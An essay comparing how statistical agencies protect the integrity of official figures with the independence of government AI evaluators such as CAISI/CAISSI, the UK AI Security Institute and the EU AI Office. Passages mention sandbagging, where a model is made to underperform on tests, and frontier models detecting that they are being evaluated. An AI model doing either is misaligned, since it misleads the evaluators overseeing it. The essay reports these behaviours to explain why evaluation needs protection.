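# What National Statistical Agencies Can Teach Public AI Evaluation Bodies About Dataset Integrity

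## What do statistical agencies and government AI evaluators have in common?

Statistical agencies are public bodies that produce official statistics, such as the inflation rate, the number of people in work and the census count, under legal and professional rules. Examples include the Bureau of Labor Statistics in the United States and the Office for National Statistics in the United Kingdom. Over the past three years, several governments have also set up public AI evaluation bodies, which test AI models and report on what they can do and what harm they might cause. Both produce numbers in which powerful people have a stake. A finance minister cares about the inflation figure, and an AI company cares about its model's score, as may a government that wants the company to succeed.

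Statistical agencies faced this problem before AI evaluators did. *Instilling Trust through Statistics* (Kroese, 2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, lists what agencies need to withstand it: a law that prevents outside interference, leaders who can choose methods and publish findings on professional judgement, enough money to compete for skilled staff, and a promise to use confidential data only for statistics. An AI evaluator plausibly needs much the same, though how far these requirements carry over depends on how similar the two kinds of measurement are.

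### Benchmarks, held-out tests and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre review about 100 critical studies, describes a benchmark as a test dataset plus a metric. The dataset pairs each input with the desired output, and the metric turns the model's successes and failures into a score, usually a single number. For example, a mathematics benchmark might hold 500 problems with known answers and report the percentage that a model gets right.

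A model's results on those 500 problems matter mainly as a guide to how it will do on new ones. The problems must therefore be new to the model, so machine-learning researchers keep test data separate from training data. In ordinary research the same team often holds both, but a held-out test also keeps its items from the developers of the models it measures.

Contamination occurs when a model gets information about a test's answers in any way other than through the ability being tested. In the simplest case, the developer collects a web page containing the questions and answers along with the rest of its training text.

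Suppose a benchmark has 100 chemistry questions, and a model can solve 60 percent of such questions unaided but has memorised the answers to 20 of them from its training text. It gets those 20 right, along with 48 of the 80 it hasn't seen, and scores 68. A second model that has seen none of the questions scores 65 and ranks lower, although it is better at chemistry. If *a* is a model's true success rate and *c* is the share of questions it has memorised, its score is *a* + *c*(1 − *a*). For a given *c*, the inflation, *c*(1 − *a*), is greatest for weak models. The same leak would add 14 points to the score of a model that could solve only 30 percent of the questions unaided, compared with 8 points for the model that could solve 60 percent. A leak that reaches every model therefore raises their scores and narrows the gaps between them, and it cannot be detected from the scores alone.

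Benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data without anyone meaning to cheat. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that several standard benchmarks were in the training set, and Meta reported similar contamination in its report on Llama 2. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites both examples and argues that leaderboard gains then became hard to interpret, since some reflected real ability and others little more than familiarity with the questions.

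### Dataset integrity

A test has dataset integrity when its items have not leaked, no interested party has distorted its content or scores, and its keepers correct errors openly. A test can meet one of these conditions and fail another. An evaluator might keep its questions secret but, under pressure, drop the subject in which a favoured company's model did badly. Or it might prevent leaks and resist pressure, but find that one answer in twenty in its key is wrong and correct them without telling anyone. Readers then couldn't tell whether a higher score came from an improved model or the corrected key.

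Official statistics have well-known failures of the same sort. Argentina's official inflation figures diverged from independent estimates in the mid-2000s, and by 2007 private analysts put inflation at up to triple the official rate. Kroese links the episode to a collapse in the statistics office's credibility, capital flight and worse policymaking. Nigeria waited 20 years to update the base year of its national accounts, then found that its economy was almost 60 percent bigger than earlier estimates. Britain acted more creditably when the response rate to its Labour Force Survey fell below 15 percent in 2023, temporarily suspending the releases based on the survey.

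The parallel is weakest for leaks. If a developer sees the test items early, every later score on them can be wrong, whereas a jobs figure is still correct even if a trader sees it an hour early and makes an unfair profit.

### Who tests AI models for governments

In the United States, government AI evaluation is the job of a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it no power to compel anyone. It makes voluntary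 agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, helps industry write voluntary standards, and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. That last duty would be unusual for a statistical agency.

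The centre had no statute of its own as of mid-2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously that June for a bill to put CAISI into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. For fiscal 2026, Congress had appropriated up to $10 million. That is about one-eighth of the budget of the centre's British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. By the time of that report, the centre had lost two directors in a year.

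An evaluator that depends on developers' consent can still test whatever is public. NIST's list of the models CAISI assessed in 2026 includes DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download and examine without the developer's agreement. NIST also publishes guidance on methods. AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state explicitly which statistical model they use to analyse their results, a requirement familiar to survey statisticians.

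Britain founded its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023. The institute describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". In July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap the science and technology ministry and move AI policy and dealings with the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). The institute cannot compel a company to share a model. In autumn 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In November a House of Commons committee listed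 "Lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in British AI policy (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Ministers had by then said that they were examining stronger legal protections, but the example in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) is the reporting of serious AI incidents, not access to models.

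Statistical agencies also depend on the cooperation of those they measure, as the low response rate to the Labour Force Survey shows. But each missing household is a small part of the sample, and an agency can often adjust for those that don't respond. An AI evaluator deals with only a handful of companies, so if one declines, the most important model of the year may go untested. Many statistical agencies can also legally require answers, at least to a census or a business survey.

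The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the evaluator with enforcement powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself and fining the provider. According to Eriksson and colleagues, the Act also relies on benchmarks to decide which of these models pose a "systemic risk" and so fall under heavier duties. A company that wants customers would like a high score, but one that wants to avoid the heavier duties may prefer a low score. Eriksson and colleagues also note that developers can program a model to underperform on tests, a practice known as sandbagging, so the Office has to watch for scores that are artificially low as well as artificially high.

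Singapore's AI Safety Institute is a research body at Nanyang Technological University, not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides Britain that have set up such organisations. Most of what follows concerns the American, British and European bodies, whose jurisdictions also have detailed codes for official statistics.

### The founding codes of official statistics

The broadest of these codes is the United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, ten short statements that European statisticians drew up as formerly communist countries rebuilt their statistical offices. The UN General Assembly has since endorsed them. The European Statistics Code of Practice covers Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and the national offices of the member states. In the United States, a federal statute and a series of directives from the White House budget office govern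 the agencies that the government formally recognises as statistical. In Britain, the Office for Statistics Regulation judges official figures against the Code of Practice for Statistics.

Professional independence is an agency's power to choose its methods and publish its results without political or commercial direction. Under the UN text, agencies should choose their methods on professional grounds. The European and British codes are more concrete and give one official, the head of the office or its chief statistician, the final say over methods and over the content and timing of releases. Most American statistical agencies are part of larger departments, so the US rules also require the parent department to support the agency's statistical work and not interfere with its judgements.

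The European and British codes require agencies to publish a calendar of release dates in advance and to limit tightly who may see the figures before release. A US directive requires the same kind of calendar for the main economic indicators. The UN principles state only that agencies should make statistics available impartially.

The UN, European, British and American rules agree most closely on confidentiality. An agency may use what a person or firm tells it only for statistics, and in the United States an official who wilfully discloses such data commits a crime. The UN text has little on revisions beyond a call for openness about sources and methods. The European code requires statistical offices to correct published errors as soon as they can and to tell the public. Under the British code, producers should explain the size and cause of revisions, and the American directive on economic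 indicators requires agencies to announce changes of method in advance.

All of this work requires funding. Kroese notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' budget has fallen 22 percent since 2010, adjusted for inflation, which limits what it can spend on staff, technology and research into better surveys.

### A respondent that studies the survey

An AI developer can train a model on the test, or on close copies of it, and can design its next model to do well on whatever the last test rewarded. Households that answer the Labour Force Survey do not prepare for it in this way. They gain nothing by appearing to be employed, and they will not change how they live to suit the questionnaire.

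*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* connects this to economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation about monetary policy: once people know how they will be assessed, they work towards the measure and lose sight of what it stood for. The article's most telling comparison is with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran until the test was over. A model may do something similar without being programmed to, because frontier models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated. The article goes too far when it says that models adapt to a test while they are taking it. In an ordinary benchmark run, the model's parameters stay fixed, and lasting adaptation comes later, when the developer trains again with the scores in mind. Even so, the evaluator is in the position of a statistical agency whose respondents change between surveys because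 they were surveyed.

The contrast with official statistics is one of degree, since a firm may also want to distort what it reports if it fears that the tax office will see its answers. The rule that data may be used only for statistical purposes exists partly to remove that fear. But for most surveys, the agency can publish the questionnaire without harm while keeping individual answers confidential to protect respondents. AI evaluators have to keep the questions themselves secret so that the respondent cannot compromise the test. A confidentiality rule copied word for word from a statistical code would therefore protect the company's data but not the test questions.

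### Earlier comparisons

Several recent proposals for better AI evaluation use product safety as a model. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw on cars, aircraft and medicines to argue that tests should track real-world performance, that measures need continual refinement, and that both require lasting institutions. Their example of refinement is car safety, which focused first on drivers' errors, then on how well the vehicle protects its occupants in a crash, and later, in Europe, on the people it might hit. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), also draws on toys and company audits. It proposes that a federal clearinghouse assign accredited private auditors to AI developers, so that no developer picks its own examiner. It prefers private auditors partly because,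 on its reading, recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less able to act independently. The Associated Press report on CAISSI also makes the comparison with government crash tests.

Product-safety regulators are a useful example, particularly for what should happen after a product goes on sale, but they are less helpful for tests that have to stay secret. A carmaker that strengthens a door frame to pass a published crash test has usually made a safer car, whereas a developer that trains on published questions may only have made a model that answers those questions well. Product-safety regulators can also keep a drug off the market or force a recall. CAISI and the UK AISI have no such power over AI models. Like statistical agencies, they can publish findings, but the effect depends on whether people believe them.

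## How do statistical agencies stop governments from bending the figures, and how often does it fail?

A government that dislikes a statistic can replace the head of the agency, overrule the method, hold back the release, cut the budget or publish its own version first. Different rules guard against each of these, and an agency can be well protected against some but not others.

### Who holds each decision

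Under the European Statistics Code of Practice, governments may appoint and dismiss the heads of statistical offices only on professional criteria, and national law must set out the grounds for dismissal. In Britain the Crown appoints the National Statistician, who works within the UK Statistics Authority under a 2007 statute. The authority's board has a non-executive majority and reports to Parliament, which puts some distance between the job and any one minister. American practice varies. Career civil servants run the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, according to a list from the American Statistical Association (2013), but the president nominates the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Senate votes on the choice. The BLS statute, published on govinfo, gives the commissioner four years in office "unless sooner removed" and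 sets no grounds for removal.

An EU regulation, as amended in 2015, also makes the agency head's final say over methods legally binding for European statistics. In Britain, ministries produce many official figures, and each ministry's senior statistician decides the methods and answers to the National Statistician on professional questions. The most detailed American rule is what statisticians call the Trust Regulation, issued by the White House budget office (OMB, 2024). It covers the 16 agencies and units that the government recognises as statistical, and each of them determines its own methods. If another rule gives that decision to an official elsewhere in the department, the official must hand it over to the agency or unit unless a statute forbids it.

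The Trust Regulation goes furthest on publication. The agency decides what to publish and when, and its parent department may not require anyone outside the agency to clear the content. If the department issues the figures itself, it may not alter them without permission from the agency's head. The agency must also be able to update its own website without going through a departmental official, who could otherwise delay a release and call it a technical problem. The European and British codes give statisticians the same power over publication and also keep statistical releases separate from ministers' statements about them.

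The rules on comment mostly concern the period before publication. American departments must forbid their staff to discuss a figure publicly until the agency releases it. Afterwards, politicians can say what they like. Under the European code, statisticians should comment publicly when someone misuses their figures, and the UK Statistics Authority writes open letters to ministers who do so.

Funding is the weakest part of all three systems. The European code calls for adequate resources, and EU law lets the head of an office comment publicly on its budget, but governments and parliaments still set the amount, as they do in Britain. An American department must present its statistical agency's budget request separately, so a cut is at least visible. The department must also explain in writing what a shortfall would mean, but only if it and the agency both conclude that the request is too small.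 Even if the department disagrees, the agency's head can report a lack of capacity to the chief statistician, the official at OMB who coordinates the system.

Enforcement of the American rule has barely begun. Inspectors general are due to make their first compliance reviews on or after 10 December 2026, and then at least every three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025). The chief statistician takes up any deficiencies they find. The upheavals of 2025 therefore happened before any scheduled compliance review.

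### Argentina's price index

In early 2007 the Argentine government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistics office, after she resisted pressure over how her staff compiled it. Official and private inflation estimates diverged soon afterwards. The government had a financial motive as well as a political one, because a lower index reduced its payments on inflation-linked bonds.

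Outsiders could check the official figures because anyone can collect prices. In a 2013 paper, the economist Alberto Cavallo built price indexes from the websites of large supermarkets in five Latin American countries, using prices from October 2007 to March 2011. His indexes roughly followed the official ones in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but in Argentina he found inflation almost three times the official rate. The similar results in the other four countries make it hard to blame the difference in Argentina on the use of online prices.

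In 2011 the government fined private consultancies that published their own inflation estimates, and opposition members of Congress began announcing an average of the private figures under parliamentary immunity. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data in 2013 and lifted the censure in 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the index. The trouble with this one statistic lasted nearly ten years. Kroese traces the collapse to chronic underfunding as well as political interference, so the office was probably already weak when the interference began.

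### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Greece had misreported its public finances for years when Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist, took over its statistics office in 2010. That November his office put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 percent of GDP, well above earlier figures. Eurostat, which had repeatedly objected to Greek data, accepted the new number without reservation.

Greek prosecutors nevertheless charged Georgiou in 2013 with inflating the deficit at the country's expense. Courts dismissed and reopened that case over several years. In 2017 an Athens court convicted him on a different charge, breach of duty, for sending the figures to Eurostat without a vote by his office's board. He received a two-year suspended sentence, and Greece's supreme court upheld the conviction in 2018.

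The European code gives the head of the statistical office the final say in order to rule out a board vote. Georgiou was therefore punished for following the code, in a country that had signed up to it. Eurostat's approval protected the deficit figure, which still stands, but did not protect Georgiou in a Greek court. Other statisticians could reasonably conclude that correcting a predecessor's false figures is riskier than leaving them alone.

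### Canada's long-form census

In 2010 the Canadian government decided to replace the compulsory long census questionnaire, which went to one in five households, with a voluntary survey. This changed how data would be collected but altered no published figures. The government said the state should not force people to answer intrusive questions. Munir Sheikh, the chief statistician, resigned that July after the responsible minister gave the impression that the agency was content with the change. Sheikh wrote that a voluntary survey could not replace a compulsory census.

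The response rate fell from about 94 percent in 2006 to about 69 percent in 2011. The government had enlarged the sample to compensate, but a larger sample only helps if the people who don't reply resemble those who do. Statistics Canada withheld results for more than a thousand small communities because the data quality was too poor. A new government brought back the compulsory form for the 2016 census.

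The law left the census questions to the cabinet, so ministers had broken no rule. Sheikh's only real power was to resign, which showed the public that the agency's experts disagreed but did not save the 2011 data. Parliament amended the law in 2017 to give the chief statistician authority over methods and to require ministers who overrule the chief statistician to do so openly. By then Sheikh's successor, Wayne Smith, had also resigned, because the agency's computers had been put under a central government IT department. He argued that this gave the department an effective veto over his work. The American Trust Regulation addresses this problem by letting an agency buy IT services elsewhere if it can't agree terms with its department's IT office.

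### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The Senate confirmed Erika McEntarfer as commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in January 2024 by 86 votes to 8 (Fortune, 2025). On 1 August 2025 the bureau published weak job growth for July and large downward revisions for the two previous months, and President Trump dismissed her that day. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) quotes posts in which he wrote that McEntarfer had "faked" job numbers before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris, and that the new numbers were "RIGGED" against him. The administration has never produced evidence for either claim.

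The accusation also assumed a power the commissioner does not have. Career economists tabulate the figures without the commissioner's input, according to Fox Business' *Trump picks veteran staffer to head Bureau of Labor Statistics*. A commissioner who wanted to fake the jobs report would need many of them to cooperate, so a president does not gain control of the numbers just by appointing a loyalist.

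Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a frequent critic of the bureau. Economists of varying politics and some Republicans objected, and the White House withdrew the nomination. At the end of January 2026 Trump announced his second choice, Brett Matsumoto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Picks BLS Economist Brett Matsumoto to Head Agency* (2026). Matsumoto had worked at the bureau since 2015. At his hearing in June he contradicted Trump by telling senators that he did not believe the bureau's data had been fabricated, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The Senate approved him on 7 August by 51 to 47, in a single vote on dozens of nominees, and he took office four days later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner* (2026). William Wiatrowski, the bureau's long-serving deputy commissioner,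 had been its acting head for a year.

The bureau kept publishing unwelcome figures throughout. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, notes that it reported job losses in some months of 2025 and 2026, and later a jump in inflation. Hours before the vote on Matsumoto, it published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. This is good evidence that the dismissal did not distort the headline numbers. Matsumoto has also promised that career staff will approve any change in method and that the bureau will announce it beforehand, with the supporting research.

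*The Nation's Data at Risk* (Bowen, Citro and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American Statistical Association, estimates that the bureau also lost about a fifth of its staff in 2025, and reports that about a third of its 36 leadership posts were vacant that November. The bureau cut the sample behind the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. It could not collect the household survey during the 43-day government shutdown that autumn, so it had no unemployment rate for October, the first such gap in its history. Most of this came from government-wide cuts and the shutdown, and would presumably have happened even if McEntarfer had kept her job.

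Other changes affect independence more directly. The administration closed ten expert advisory committees serving six statistical agencies. It also replaced the career chief statistician and the acting director of the Census Bureau with political appointees who already had other full-time posts. The chief statistician is supposed to follow up when inspectors find that a department has broken the Trust Regulation, so a political appointee will now handle complaints about political interference. By late July 2026, only six of the 13 main statistical agencies had permanent heads (Crosby and Pierson, 2026, *New Report Documents Continued Staffing, Leadership Strains at Federal Statistical Agencies*).

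The administration also plans to remove job protections from an estimated 50,000 career employees whose work influences policy, under a new employment category called Schedule Policy/Career. Erica Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, told Mutikani she feared the government would apply it to statisticians, who have no say in policy but whose numbers affect it. If it does, the people who compile the figures could lose the protection that made the commissioner's dismissal less dangerous.

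### What the dismissal cost

Groshen is also one of the economists who have tried to estimate the episode's economic cost. Bloom and colleagues used a daily index that counts newspaper articles mentioning uncertainty about economic policy. They compared its average in the week before the dismissal with its average in the week that began that day, then used earlier research on uncertainty and output to estimate how much production the rise would cost. They put the loss at about $20 billion, compared with a BLS budget of $704 million. On their baseline estimate, preserving trust in official statistics yields about $25 in benefits for every dollar of the agency's budget.

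The authors call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it deserves no more weight than that. A bad jobs report and new tariff rates came out in the same days and would have made newspapers write about uncertainty anyway. A comparison of two weeks cannot easily separate their effects from that of the dismissal. Converting newspaper articles into dollars adds further doubt. The sign of the effect seems plausible to me, but only because nobody has suggested that the dismissal had a benefit.

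Bowen and colleagues report surveys in which the share of American adults who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 57 percent in June 2025 to 55 percent in August and 52 percent in September. The dismissal may have contributed to the decline, but the polls can't separate its effect from that of other events that summer.

### A bill to protect agency heads

In August 2025 George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced H.R. 4907 in response. It covers the BLS, the Census Bureau, the National Center for Education Statistics and the Bureau of Justice Statistics. As the Census Project's *Statistical Agency Integrity and Independence Act* describes it, the bill would let the president remove the head of one of these agencies only for proven inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the president could not base that finding on the content or timing of any statistic.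 Heads would serve staggered six-year terms, longer than a president's, and would have final authority over methods, publications and release dates. The bill would also ban political tests in hiring and promotion.

Under these provisions, dismissing McEntarfer for the reasons Trump gave would have been unlawful. The draft still needs work, because its transitional rules provide for ten initial appointments but it names only four agencies. When the Census Project analysed the bill in early 2026, it had four cosponsors, all Democrats, and was awaiting action in three House committees.

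Even if Congress passed the bill, the courts might strike down its central protection. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not shield the single director of a consumer finance regulator from dismissal at will. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court declined to make the rule depend on how much power an agency has, which weakens the argument supporters could make that a statistical agency is different because it regulates nobody. The bill's provisions on methods and publication look safer because they limit what a president's appointee can be told to do, without limiting the president's power to dismiss the appointee.

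### Changing the method instead of the number

Most manipulation is probably less crude than inventing an inflation rate. *Many Shades of Wrong* (Roberto Aragão and Lukas Linsi, 2020) distinguishes outright falsification from subtler practices. Officials can bias their estimates where data are missing, or pick whichever defensible method gives the most welcome result. They can also arrange the underlying activity so that applying the rules honestly produces a flattering number. Greece did this in 2001, when a currency swap with Goldman Sachs lowered its reported debt although it still owed the money.

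The typology is useful because each practice leaves different evidence. A false number contradicts the agency's own records, and a staff member can expose it. A convenient choice of method may be consistent with those records, since every step is on file, and some respectable statistician would defend it. The timing of the change or the lack of a published reason may be the only sign. Benchmarks also involve many choices of method, such as how many attempts each model gets at a question, and an evaluator could use them to reverse a ranking without altering any answers.

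Governments can also stop collecting data. In September 2025 the US Department of Agriculture ended its annual survey of food insecurity, then suspended a dozen staff of its statistical agency while it investigated who had told the *Wall Street Journal* about the decision. Bowen and colleagues reasonably ask why an agency would treat the end of a public survey as a secret. They also cite a Politico report that the department had delayed a forecast of a wider farm trade deficit. The National Center for Education Statistics lost about 95 percent of its staff. An administration is entitled to drop a survey it no longer wants to pay for, and some surveys do stop being useful, so the test is whether it first consulted users and gave its reasons.

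Interference with methods has continued in 2026. Crosby and Pierson report new restrictions on the techniques that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis use to protect privacy in published data. Whatever the merits of those techniques, the Trust Regulation assigns this kind of professional decision to the agencies.

### Do freer countries publish truer figures?

Nobody knows how often governments bend their statistics, because the known cases are the ones where somebody could check. Economists have therefore looked for indirect evidence. The best-known attempt, a 2022 paper by Luis Martínez, compared reported economic growth in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013 with the growth of night-time light seen by satellites. Light tends to increase as an economy grows, and governments have little reason to fake it.

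Martínez found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in less free countries, and he estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35 percent. If a given increase in light goes with reported growth of 4 percent in a democracy, a comparable autocracy would report about 5.4 percent. The gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. For instance, it appeared after countries had become too rich to qualify for the World Bank's cheapest loans, when a low income no longer helped them.

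The argument holds only if light and true output are related in the same way under both kinds of government. It could fail if, for example, autocracies grow more through heavy industry, and industry adds less light per dollar than household spending does. The satellites of that period also recorded very bright cities poorly. But Martínez checked many differences between countries, and industrial structure can't easily explain the pattern around loan eligibility. I therefore trust the direction of his result more than the 35 percent figure.

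A cruder test uses Benford's law, which describes a pattern found in many datasets: about 30 percent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. In 2011, Bernhard Rauch and colleagues applied it to economic data that EU governments had sent to Eurostat, and found that Greece's figures departed from the pattern more than those of any other euro country. But a departure can have innocent causes, and a normal pattern is weak evidence that the figures are honest, because a government that reduced every figure by the same percentage would generally leave the pattern intact.

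None of this measures the independence of statistical agencies. Democracies also tend to have a free press, opposition parties and independent courts, any of which might keep figures honest even where the statistics law is weak. Democracy is not enough either, since Argentina and Greece were both democracies when they published false figures.

### Which protections held

The protections that worked best involved many people in producing the figures. At the BLS, career staff compiled and published them under an acting commissioner much as before. Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist at the Labor Department, argued in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* that whistleblowers would expose any tampering, and that lost trust and withheld resources might do more harm in the long run. The record so far fits her view. Argentina shows how this protection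 can fail. The government there interfered with the staff who compiled the index, and only people outside the office could show what had happened.

Outside checks also worked well. Eurostat accepted Georgiou's figures on their merits, and Cavallo used supermarket prices to measure Argentine inflation independently. The Senate confirmation requirement helped stop Antoni's appointment, but it could not protect McEntarfer from dismissal once she was in office.

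Her four-year term was protected only by custom, since the statute had always allowed dismissal. William Beach, whom Trump appointed in his first presidency, had served out his term under President Biden, and people had come to think of the post as protected. The career status of the chief statistician and the advisory committees also depended on each administration's willingness to keep them, as Canada's compulsory long-form census had. Even a term fixed by law gives limited protection. The director of the Census Bureau has a five-year term, meant to insulate the post from politics, but Robert Santos resigned partway through his in February 2025, which allowed a political appointee to become acting director.

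None of the three systems has a rule that guarantees its statistical agencies' funding. Crosby and Pierson count eight American statistical agencies that have lost at least 18 percent of their purchasing power since 2009, under presidents of both parties. To modernise the American system, Beach, Groshen and colleagues propose a shared innovation fund and multi-year budgets, though Congress would still have to approve the money.

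## How independent are government AI evaluators?

The American Trust Regulation does not cover the centre that tests AI models for the US government, and the British and European statistical codes don't apply to the UK AI Security Institute or the EU AI Office. All three evaluators are part of the executive, so their independence depends mostly on custom and on the restraint of the people above them, and there was little of either in Washington in 2026.

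### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, but he lasted only four days. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him, partly out of dislike of Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports a milder account from the Commerce Department, which said it picked someone else while Burns was still joining and thanked him for his willingness to serve. Neither account includes any complaint about his competence.

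His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

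The job has no fixed term and doesn't require Senate confirmation, so no rule prevented any of this, and the White House never had to give a reason in Burns's case. When Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, he had to do it publicly and give a reason, which people could then check and reject.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and invites developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, a summary of the Journal's story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials.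 CAISI could still test models and share the results within government. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but the White House spokeswoman it quoted did not deny the story, saying only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy. In the letter, published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he accepted the security case for involving the National Security Agency but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He pointed out that CAISI's published work had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

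Publication did not stop immediately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, a month after the reported instruction, but it quotes the developer's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have released it on 17 July or later. A second report, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), followed on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot launched the model.

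Both reports found Chinese models well behind the best American ones. The administration may have allowed publication only where the results favored American companies, but confidentiality could also explain the pattern. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and Moonshot was about to release Kimi K3 in the same way, so a report on either reveals little confidential information, whereas CAISI sees unreleased American models by agreement with their developers.

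The GLM-5.2 report also makes it less likely that the June pause was a security ban meant to keep American models' scores from the public, because CAISI included such scores in it for comparison. Officials would have had to make an exception for this report. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57 percent of the available marks and GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent.

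CAISI's staff seem to have chosen their own methods for this assessment. For the capability tests, they switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers cannot do. That could have exaggerated the American lead, but CAISI disclosed it and gave a sensible reason: it wanted to measure the most that each model can do. CAISI also contradicted the developer, Z.ai, which had placed its model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test it had written itself. None of this suggests that anyone outside CAISI interfered with the scores.

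### From August to November

On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain the departures of both directors and the block on reports. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the administration had instructed it in the AI Action Plan to study the subject and publish "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 report supports this complaint, since it covers capabilities, hijacking and safeguards but not censorship.

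His letter is weaker evidence on other points. He relies on press reports for the block on publication, so the letter doesn't independently confirm them. He also treats Fall's departure as an ousting by the White House, whereas Axios had reported a resignation.

Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that in September Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became CAISSI that autumn. The new name itself matters little, but the department can change the centre's mission about as easily, because the centre has no statute behind it.

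On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a senior Commerce official as saying that Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. If that is right, the White House has helped run the centre since about April, when Burns was removed and well before the pause on reports.

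In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP article, carried by ABC News, also says that the centre has stopped publishing its research. An informal reporting line is hard for Congress or an inspector to examine because it may not be documented. Outsiders have also had trouble getting documents on the wider programme. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to give a nonprofit key papers on its voluntary testing scheme, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit.

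### The case for closer control

The security argument has some force, because a detailed report on which attacks a model can complete might help someone break into a computer network, which an inflation figure cannot do. A short pause while officials work out what is safe to publish would be reasonable, but this one had lasted five months by the time of the AP article. The known exceptions were the two reports on Chinese models.

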